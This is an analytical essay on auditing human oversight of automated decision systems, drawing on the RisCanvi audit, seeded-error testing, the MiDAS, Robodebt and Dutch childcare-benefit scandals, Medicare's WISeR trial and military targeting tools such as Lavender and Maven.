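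Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit commissioned by the Catalan authorities, allows a rough estimate of how many wrong predictions staff could have corrected. In full assessments of violent reoffending, 14.5 per cent of predictions were wrong, counting only "high" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. If staff overrode 3.2 per cent of predictions, they could have corrected at most 22 per cent of the wrong ones. But the 3.2 and 14.5 per cent figures cover different periods and types of risk, and a reviewer could not have foreseen every error.

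Dribia's results also show why an auditor should not accept an accuracy figure in place of a catch rate. The short screening test for breaches of the terms of leave was 96 per cent accurate but identified none of the people who went on to commit one. Breaches followed about 0.5 per cent of assessments, so rating everyone as low risk would have been about 99.5 per cent accurate. The measured sensitivity also depends on what counts as an error. An official report from 2014 counted both medium and high ratings as predictions of reoffending and reported a sensitivity of 77 per cent. Dribia used newer data, counted only high ratings, and found a sensitivity of 28 per cent for violent reoffending.

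*El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) concludes that human supervision of VioGén and RisCanvi is ineffective in practice. That may be right, but its main technical source on RisCanvi is Dribia's audit, which tested the algorithm and not the people reviewing it. There is also evidence that agreeing with the tool is often reasonable. A profile of the researcher Carlos Castillo published by ICREA, a Catalan research institution, describes RisCanvi as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) found that people who saw predictions from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi adjusted their own towards them and became somewhat more accurate. One of the researchers had helped to create RisCanvi.

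Auditors also need to know which version they are testing. RisCanvi's designer told Euronews (2024) that the algorithm had changed substantially since 2015, but Dribia found that three of its five scores still used weights set in 2010. The Catalan government planned another update for 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Ara also reported that 79 per cent of prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, so override rates provide no information about them.

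### Planting known errors

Seeded errors, which are planted among real cases on purpose, directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Airports use them in X-ray screening, where software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. The benefits agency could take closed claims that a tribunal found to be in order, change the identifying details, and put them in the review queue with a recommendation to suspend payment.

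Suppose caseworkers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors. With *p* as the share caught, *n* as the number of seeds and *z* = 1.96, a standard 95 per cent interval for the true catch rate is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 60 to 78 per cent. The interval narrows slowly as the number of seeds grows.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
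| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

The auditor should also express the result as the number of people affected. The agency flags 200 claims a day, of which about 120 are valid. With a catch rate of 70 per cent, 36 people with valid claims would lose their payments each day. The interval of 60 to 78 per cent puts that number between 26 and 48.

A hundred seeded errors are enough to judge an office of 20 caseworkers as a whole, but not each caseworker, who would get about five. A caseworker who catches only 60 per cent of errors has an 8 per cent chance of catching all five, so if all 20 performed at that level, one or two would probably have perfect scores. The agency also has to plant claims with correct recommendations, since a caseworker could catch every seeded error by rejecting every recommendation.

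### Checking real decisions again

Seeded errors show how reviewers handle the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, a second team can recheck a random sample of real decisions without seeing the score or the first reviewer's conclusion. The sample should include cases where the first reviewer accepted the system's output and cases where they overrode it, and the second team has to check the original sources.

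If the second team checks 300 decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent. With an error rate of *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* decisions is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 300 decisions, this chance falls to 5 per cent when *e* is about 0.01. The upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so an agency that wants to rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000 decisions without an error. These figures assume that the team notices every error. If it notices only 70 per cent of them, the limit for 300 decisions rises to about 1.4 per cent.

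The two teams will sometimes disagree, and the auditor must not drop those cases because they are difficult. Dropping them can distort the result. In Yorke, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent when the analysis kept only the questions on which all eight configurations of the model agreed, although no label had changed. A third reader should settle each disagreement, and any case that remains unsettled should stay in the total.

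### Unflagged cases, review times and appeals

Checking a random sample of unflagged claims can reveal overpayments the system missed. Suppose caseworkers check 660 of these claims and find 16 overpayments, or 2.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 3.9 per cent, so with 800 unflagged claims a day, the system would miss between 12 and 31 overpayments daily. The check would still miss undeclared cash work.

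Logs of review time are easy to collect and can prove that a check did not happen. If reading the income records takes five minutes, a caseworker who accepted a suspension after 40 seconds did not read them. A long review time is much weaker evidence that a check did happen, since the caseworker may have left the file open while doing something else. The auditor should look at the share of very short reviews rather than the average, which a few long cases can raise.

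Appeals reveal facts that neither the system nor the caseworker had, but they are a poor measure of how common errors are. Suppose the agency stops payments to 1,000 claimants, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 of the 100 appeal and 15 win, successful appeals suggest an error rate of 1.5 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. People who are ill, afraid or unaware of the mistake do not appeal, and claimants whom the agency overpaid have no reason to. Some systems also make it difficult or impossible to appeal. The Polish job centres offered no appeal against a profile, and one man told researchers that he did not know he had a profile. In Catalonia, prisoners would find it very hard to challenge a RisCanvi score because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker.

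The benefits agency could fit these tests into the ten hours a day it had set aside for unflagged claims. Five seeded claims at 42 minutes each take three and a half hours, and five full rechecks take five hours. The remaining hour and a half covers 11 unflagged claims. In a quarter with 60 working days, this comes to 300 seeded claims, 300 rechecked decisions and 660 unflagged claims.

### How tests lose their value

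Reviewers learn to recognise seeds and warn one another about them. A planted claim may have an old form number, a phone number that nobody answers, or the same late payslip as last month's test. The measured catch rate then rises, but reviewers miss real errors as often as before. An auditor can detect this by comparing the catch rates for new and reused seeds, and by checking whether the second team is also finding fewer errors.

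Managers can manipulate the tests too, particularly if their own performance rating depends on the results. They may plant obvious errors, announce the test week, or give the planted errors to their best staff. Someone outside the office should therefore choose which errors to plant and assign them to staff at random. The best ones to use are recent real errors, including those the second team found.

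Test results also go out of date when the system, the caseload or the staff change. Dribia recommended an automatic report on RisCanvi's accuracy and bias at least every six months. An agency cannot test its decisions properly unless it records what happened after them, however many reviewers it has. Dribia had usable outcomes on general and violent reoffending for only 2,251 of the more than 104,000 full assessments the prisons had carried out. It recommended that the authorities systematically record whether prisoners reoffend, including after release.

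### Results that should trigger action

Before it sees any test results, the organisation should decide how much harm it will accept and, from that, what it will do about a bad result. If the benefits agency will tolerate no more than six wrongful suspensions a day among its 120 wrong flags, its reviewers must catch at least 95 per cent of them. Catching 70 out of 100 in a test would be a clear failure. Catching all 100 would only just pass, because the lower confidence limit would be about 96 per cent.

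| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the catch rate is below the minimum | Stop new suspensions based on the system's flags until the agency has fixed the cause and repeated the test |
| The interval includes the minimum | Plant more errors, and treat the result as a failure if the harm is hard to undo |
| The second team finds a wrongful suspension | Restore the payment and search for every other claim with the same cause |
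| The unflagged sample contains more overpayments than the agency expected when it set the threshold | Return the threshold to its owner for a new decision |
| More than one acceptance in 20 took less time than reading the records requires | Recheck those claims and reduce the daily load |
| Three appeals succeed for the same reason in a month | Suspend the rule concerned and reopen earlier decisions made under it |

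Reducing the number of wrong flags may be a better response to a low catch rate than more training, which is often tried first. Correcting the data on late wages would remove 60 of the agency's 120 wrong flags and halve the number of wrongful suspensions, from 36 to 18 a day, even if caseworkers caught the same share of wrong flags as before. If the agency keeps failing after such repairs, the people who approved the system have to decide whether to withdraw it.

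### Planting errors safely

A reviewer will sometimes approve a seeded error, so the organisation must make sure that the approval has no real effect. The benefits agency should use invented claimants, with addresses and bank details that belong to nobody. The payment system should hold a list of seeded claims that caseworkers cannot see, and block any action on them. A separate check should compare each batch of letters with the same list before the letters go out. Staff should first test both safeguards on a copy of the system, and someone who can cancel a seeded claim should be on duty whenever one is in the queue. After the caseworker decides, the system should show that the claim was a test and delete it from the live records, so that nobody later counts it as fraud or trains the model on it.

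The targeting staff should not put false targets on a live list, because one failed safeguard could send a real order to a firing unit. They can instead test analysts on a separate system with no connection to weapons, using past sites whose true purpose is now known. Analysts will know it is an exercise and will probably do better than they would in real work. The radiologists who read mammograms also did better in the laboratory than at work, though cancers were more common in the laboratory. If analysts do badly even in the exercise, the commander has good reason to doubt their performance in a war. A second team can also recheck a random sample of real targets after approval but before the strike. This tests the reviewers on live cases, and finding an error prevents a mistaken attack.

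Seeding test files is also dangerous where reviewers deal with emergencies, because a police officer who knows that some files are tests may dismiss a woman's real and alarming report as one. Officers should know about the tests but must treat every file as real until the system marks it as a test. The force should also stop seeding test files when officers are short of time for real ones.

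## Benefit and fraud systems that ran with little human review

In the 2010s, agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands accused large numbers of benefit claimants of fraud or demanded money back from them, without enough checking to prevent mistakes. Courts and official inquiries later examined all three cases, so the errors are unusually well documented.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

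Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Until then, its staff had decided whether a claimant had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan says that a consulting firm, CSG, thought staff were too reluctant to find fraud and wanted the agency to change that culture. But CSG also advised that the software should only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would still have been easier. The agency instead let the software decide by itself.

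MiDAS was a set of if-then rules that the agency had written. It compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had declared, and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two did not match. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had knowingly deceived the agency. The questionnaire included no warning that failing to reply would count as fraud. If they did reply, certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, but the software could not assess it.

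The system then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. She had stopped claiming in 2013 and admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Her failure to reply was partly her own doing, but it was only evidence that she had stopped reading the agency's messages. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by a law professor who represented claimants, adds that some findings concerned claims from as far back as 2007, and that letters went to addresses people had left years before.

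The agency had also lost a third of its staff a year before its software began producing fraud findings in bulk. According to Associated Press' *Michigan agency defends handling of unemployment fraud* (2013), the agency went from 1,200 employees to 800 in October 2012, and those who left included 20 people whose main job was to attend hearings. Officials were reportedly told to attend fraud hearings only if at least $15,000 was at stake. Kohl says the state replaced many of its staff with computers, whereas CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) attributed the cuts to an improving economy. The economy explains at least some of the cuts, since 177 of the workers were temporary staff hired during the recession, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (2012).

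### What Michigan found when it rechecked the cases

Michigan later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases rechecked | Findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
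| Software, followed by referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts give an error rate of 93 per cent, and Kohl applies it to more than 60,000 findings. The 93 per cent rate comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). In the final results, the reversal rate for all rechecked cases was about 70 per cent.

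Even the lower figure for software alone is hard to defend. If 15 per cent of accusations are right, the threshold formula justifies making them only if missing a fraud is nearly six times as bad as making a false accusation.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The state said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Some reversals meant only that the agency could not prove its case. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, 72 per cent of reversals concerned wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would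 appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. The US Department of Labor disallowed this method, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many did not.

Investigators still let through thousands of fraud findings that the state could not support, as the 44 per cent reversal rate shows. They probably received different kinds of case, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent does not measure how many errors they caught. Staff who decided a case used the same rules as the software, and those rules required a finding of fraud if the claimant had not replied. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by computer. Twenty of the 41 policies that Green examined similarly restrict decisions made solely by automated means. A ban of this kind would not have covered the investigators' cases, because a person had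 taken part in them.

It was also hard to tell afterwards whether a person had taken part in a decision. The companies that helped build MiDAS argued in court that software had not decided the plaintiffs' cases alone. An agency official testified that an examiner had made the findings against one plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk. But her file showed the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, beside each change of status, and the changes took place within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

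### How the errors surfaced, and who paid for them

People inside the agency had objected. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody acted on his advice, according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from 2014, said she turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 because staff told her the system found fraud too often. Even so, when a federal official wrote the next month that software was not allowed to make such findings, she replied that the regulations contained no such limit. The Department of Labor formally found a violation that November.

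Other staff saw the consequences but had no authority to act on them. The head of the unit that collected overpayments could not stop a collection. When claimants called to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call another number. The unit that dealt with bankrupt claimants prepared files for the state's lawyers without checking whether the fraud finding was valid.

Appealing on time did not always help either. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested before the deadline, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. In September the agency reviewed what he had submitted, declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. The court ruled 4–3 that people in his position could sue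 the state for damages.

Michigan's class action settlement over its unemployment agency's faulty automated system came to $20 million (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that about 3,000 people received payments and describes claimants who had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. The average payment was therefore roughly $6,700 before legal fees. The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). Separately, the state said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. Kohl reported that the agency was still pursuing people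 who had missed the 30-day deadline, including some who had never received the letter.

The state had a financial interest in fraud findings, and a sudden rise in accusations looked like success in its accounts. Its fund of penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The fund also held penalties from people who had committed fraud, and its growth does not prove that anyone wanted false accusations.

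After August 2015, trained staff made every fraud finding and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. Kohl told Michigan Public (2020) that this had dramatically reduced wrongful accusations, but she gave no figures. The agency had also stopped averaging wages, so human review may not account for the whole reduction.

### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on income averaging. The welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the income people declared each fortnight with the tax office's annual records. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could require an employer to supply payslips if the claimant had none. Under Robodebt, claimants had to explain mismatches themselves. If they did not reply, or no longer had payslips from several years earlier, the system spread their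 income evenly over the year or the period the employer had reported.

A hypothetical claimant earns $26,000 in a year. For ten fortnights she works full-time at festivals and claims nothing. For the other 16 she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She finds casual work in four of those fortnights and declares it correctly.

| Fortnights | Actual earnings per fortnight | Correct benefit per fortnight | Benefit per fortnight after averaging |
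|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 at festivals, not claiming | $2,300 | none | none |
| 12 without work | $0 | $500 | $50 |
| 4 with casual work | $750 | $175 | $50 |

The recipient's average income is $1,000 a fortnight, so the system calculates that she should have received $50 per payment, or $800 in total. She correctly received $6,700, so the agency demands $5,900 even though she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but they seldom need unemployment benefit for part of a year.

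By late 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The letters only asked about a mismatch, and some led to no debt, so comparing them with the earlier 20,000 a year does not show that debts rose by a thousand per cent or more, as people often say. The comparison does show how much investigation the agency had handed over, since its staff could not have made enquiries with employers at anything like that rate.

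The first authoritative warnings about the scheme changed little. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the ruling helped the claimant but the scheme continued. Legal aid lawyers then took test cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded one, brought by Deanna Amato, and stopped relying on averages alone.

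The Royal Commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In 2018 an outside law firm gave similar advice, which the department left in draft. More caseworkers would not have fixed this problem, because a caseworker who followed the policy would have applied the same unlawful average. Someone with authority over the policy had to stop it, and several such people had been told enough to question it.

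When the Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. The government had to refund the money it had collected and pay a further A$112 million. A second settlement added A$475 million in compensation, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people were to receive tax-free payments that would not reduce their benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed the necessary bill in September 2026, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records.

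The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. Similar problems have continued elsewhere in the welfare system. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers without considering their circumstances, which a 2022 law required it to do. Penalties resumed in October 2026 over the objections of welfare groups, which told the government that legal concerns remained unresolved, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

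### Dutch officials who did not know why a family was suspect

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, officials did review the software's results before a decision was made. The tax administration paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and worked out the exact amount later. After a fraud scandal in 2013, politicians demanded stricter controls. The administration introduced a model that scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores.

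Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that the Dutch officials received no explanation of why a score was high. They had to search the whole file for something wrong, whereas a caseworker who knows that the system has flagged a mismatch in March can check that month. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's use of applicants' nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Without the reasons for a score, officials could not have noticed that nationality had helped put a family on the list.

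Most files contain some gap if a person searches long enough, and the administration applied a rule that made small gaps ruinous. For example, parents who received €12,000 in a year but could not prove that they had paid the last €500 of their own share of the costs would have to repay the full €12,000. If the administration also decided that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it refused them a payment plan. Officials with discretion could have made the repayment fit the mistake, but the administration had given up any attempt to do so.

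Parents and their lawyers fought these demands for years, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017, the National Ombudsman had criticised the treatment of one group of more than 200 families. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the administration, the government, parliament and the courts had all failed, and the government resigned the following month. Engstrom puts the number of wrongly accused families at 20,000.

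The model was not to blame for all of these cases. In some of the harshest investigations, people chose to target everyone who used a particular childminding agency. The all-or-nothing rule was also an interpretation of the law that officials and judges shared, and it made being flagged by the model extremely expensive. The state later offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but some families had already spent years in debt.

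### Medicare's trial of paid reviewers

A current American trial has a formal human check on every refusal. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, traditionally paid for most treatments without prior approval and audited some claims afterwards. It began the trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use software to review requests for selected treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators and certain knee operations. Doctors who do not ask for approval beforehand face a review before Medicare pays them.

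The software can help approve a request quickly, but a qualified clinician must confirm any refusal. Clinicians can then spend their limited time checking for wrongful refusals, which can leave patients without treatment, although some wasteful treatments will be approved as a result. MiDAS did the opposite and left the most harmful decisions to the software. A doctor can also resubmit a refused request with more evidence, as often as necessary.

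The companies have a financial reason to favour refusals, because each receives a share of the spending it averts, adjusted for measures of quality. With a 10 per cent share, a company would earn $800 if a clinician confirmed the refusal of an $8,000 operation and the refusal stood. If the clinician overrode the refusal, the company would earn nothing and would still have paid for the clinician's time. This incentive can affect reviews even if nobody pressures the clinician, because the company decides how many cases a clinician reviews in an hour, what the screen shows and whose contract it renews. If a refusal harms a patient, the clinician who signed it may also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a process they had little control over.

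Refused patients seem to appeal too rarely for appeals to limit this incentive much, judging by Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare cover. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2018 that patients and doctors had appealed only about 1 per cent of these insurers' refusals, and that the insurers had overturned about 75 per cent of those they reviewed on appeal. In a separate audit in 2022, the inspector general found that 13 per cent of refused requests for prior approval had met Medicare's rules. If both audits' rates applied to the same 1,000 refusals, 130 would be wrong and appeals would correct at most eight. The audits covered different years and partly different kinds of refusal, so this estimate is rough.

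WISeR's refusal rate and reported savings will therefore be weak evidence of whether the clinicians are a real check. To find out, Medicare would need independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of refusals. It could also pay for the clinicians' work at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on the savings.

### A benefit that needs few reviewers

Engstrom objects to the constant retelling of the MiDAS story because the worst cases do not show how agencies ordinarily use software. This criticism is fair, since the three scandals are famous for going wrong and cannot show how often automation fails.

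Dutch child benefit, which goes to many of the same families, is a counterexample. Zouridis and colleagues found that computers make most of the decisions on it. No scandal like the one over childcare benefit followed. The absence of a scandal is weaker evidence than a measured error rate, but the two benefits differ in ways that make the better result unsurprising.

Child benefit is a fixed amount that depends mainly on a child's age and where the family lives, both recorded in official registers. Childcare benefit depended on income, working hours and the cost of care, which parents had to estimate in advance and prove afterwards. Parents can see when their child benefit is wrong, and the sum at stake is modest. When the agency lacks data, it sends the claim to an official, whereas in Michigan missing information led to an accusation.

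How much human review an automatic decision needs also depends on its purpose. If software pays the wrong person, the agency can usually ask for the money back, but if it accuses someone of fraud, that person can lose their home before anyone looks at the case. An agency could reasonably let software make payments with only occasional checks and still require a person with real evidence to make any accusation.

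### Checking by claimants and courts

None of the agencies in the three scandals eliminated the work of establishing what had happened. They passed it to the people they accused.

| Place | What the agency stopped establishing | What the claimant had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Whether the person meant to deceive | A reply within 10 or 14 days, with answers that did not trigger a fraud finding |
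| Australia | What the person earned in each fortnight | Payslips, sometimes from years earlier |
| Netherlands | How much the family had really been overpaid | Proof of every childcare payment |

Centrelink was often better placed to obtain employment records, because it could compel an employer to produce them, whereas a former employee could only ask. Collecting records also takes longer when it is done late, because people move and employers close. The work falls on those least able to do it, such as an unemployed person with no lawyer, who has to answer an accusation that software generated in a fraction of a second.

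Automation sometimes saved agencies little work. Spending an hour on each of the 40,195 cases that MiDAS decided alone would have occupied about 12 investigators for the 22 months that the automatic findings lasted. Spending three hours on each would have occupied about 37, far fewer than the 400 people the agency had just lost. The agency later had to recheck all the cases and fight the lawsuits as well.

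Tribunals received much of the work that the agencies had dropped. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that Michigan's backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. That total included disputes unrelated to fraud, and the backlog had begun to grow before MiDAS started. Even without a backlog, a tribunal usually corrects one decision at a time, as Carney did in Australia.

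A higher court can strike down the rule for everyone, which no caseworker can do, but it acts slowly. Bauserman's bill arrived in December 2014, and the Bauserman settlement paid out in 2024. Courts may also side with the agency, as the Dutch Council of State did for years before acknowledging that it had held to the strict rule for too long.

An agency can take back some of this work without hiring a reviewer for every claim. If a claimant doesn't answer a letter, it can telephone them or ask their employer instead of raising a debt. It can leave the money with the claimant until an appeal is over. When it loses an appeal, it can treat the loss as a sign that the rule may be faulty, and require someone with power over the rule to respond. Had Centrelink taken this last step in 2017, Carney's rulings would have obliged the government either to defend averaging before a higher court or to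 stop using it, more than two years before it conceded.

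## Military targeting with few reviewers

A targeting staff has to find its mistakes before anyone fires. The benefit agencies could leave some of their checking to claimants and courts afterwards, and some claimants eventually got their money back. For more than 20 years, armed forces have relied on small crews and staffs to catch targeting mistakes in time while using systems that work faster than they do.

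### Patriot crews in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile killed both crew members of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The system had classified the Tornado as a hostile missile that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had limited information about other aircraft in the area.

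In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic, which suits a battery under heavy missile attack. But in a month of fighting, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

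The board recommended giving crews more involvement and control. It also criticised the poor identification of friendly aircraft and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. Fixing those faults matters at least as much, because a crew with more control but no second source of information cannot check whether the radar track is right.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army has used software to produce thousands of targets in Gaza. One system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Another, Lavender, scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, the army's former chief of staff, said that its new system generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the army said it had struck about 15,000 targets in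 35 days.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A woman's name would have been an obvious error, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. This check could not catch other errors the officers described, such as marking a man because he shared a militant's name and nickname or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

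One person could get through 37,000 names in about five weeks by spending 20 seconds on each. If each name took an hour, 20 reviewers would need nearly a year to finish the list.

According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake. But a sample measures accuracy at one threshold, and the officers said the threshold kept changing. When commanders wanted more targets, staff accepted lower scores, which added people with weaker links to an armed group. The error rate among the added names was probably higher, so the army would have needed a new sample each time the threshold fell.

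The number of civilians the army was prepared to kill in one strike reportedly changed as well. Abraham's sources said that early in the war, officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant and more than 100 to kill a senior commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed, but said its conduct remained lawful. The evidence for changing limits is therefore better than the evidence for the 20-second check, which is based on a few people's memories.

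The army denied the central claims about Lavender. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since the army could require an independent examination and analysts could still spend only 20 seconds on it. Records of review times and rejected names would help to settle the matter, but the army has not published any.

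### How Maven grew

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software find people and vehicles in drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew the following year after protests, and Palantir replaced it. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the project produced both detection models and the Maven Smart System, a single display that combines drone, radar, satellite and text feeds.

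Project Maven's first models detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). By 2024, Manson reported in Bloomberg, Maven could identify a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps.

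The same Bloomberg article gave one of the few published figures for an individual reviewer's speed. A targeting officer said he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Some of the time saved had probably been spent on searching and typing. Like the corps' claim that 20 people now do the work of 2,000, this figure does not show how much time remained for judgment.

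An incident in Syria shows how detection software can influence a human decision. In October 2019, while US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Barakat, the survivor, three farm workers were on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and Shabibi reports that it never released the results of a second review.

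The software may have been right that there was a vehicle, but the commander still had to judge, in the middle of a raid, whether the people in it were fighters. Without Maven, he might never have faced that question. If they had been fighters, the detection could have saved his own soldiers. More detections therefore mean that commanders must make more of these judgments, both when the people detected are fighters and when they are not.

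Use of Maven then spread quickly. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night, and a Central Command official told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets in the region. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users. In 2026 the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that the system would become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the military's budget.

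### Targets in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. That is one target every 86 seconds on the first day, and an average of just over 400 a day for the rest of the month.

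Those rates do not show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. US Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, about "preselected lists of targets" for the initial strikes. Staff could have worked on such lists for months or years, so the first day's targets may have had much more review than the 86 seconds suggest, though their records also had more time to go out of date. Later targets may have had less review, since people had to find and approve them during the war. The public record does not show how many of the 13,000 were preselected, or how many proposed targets reviewers rejected.

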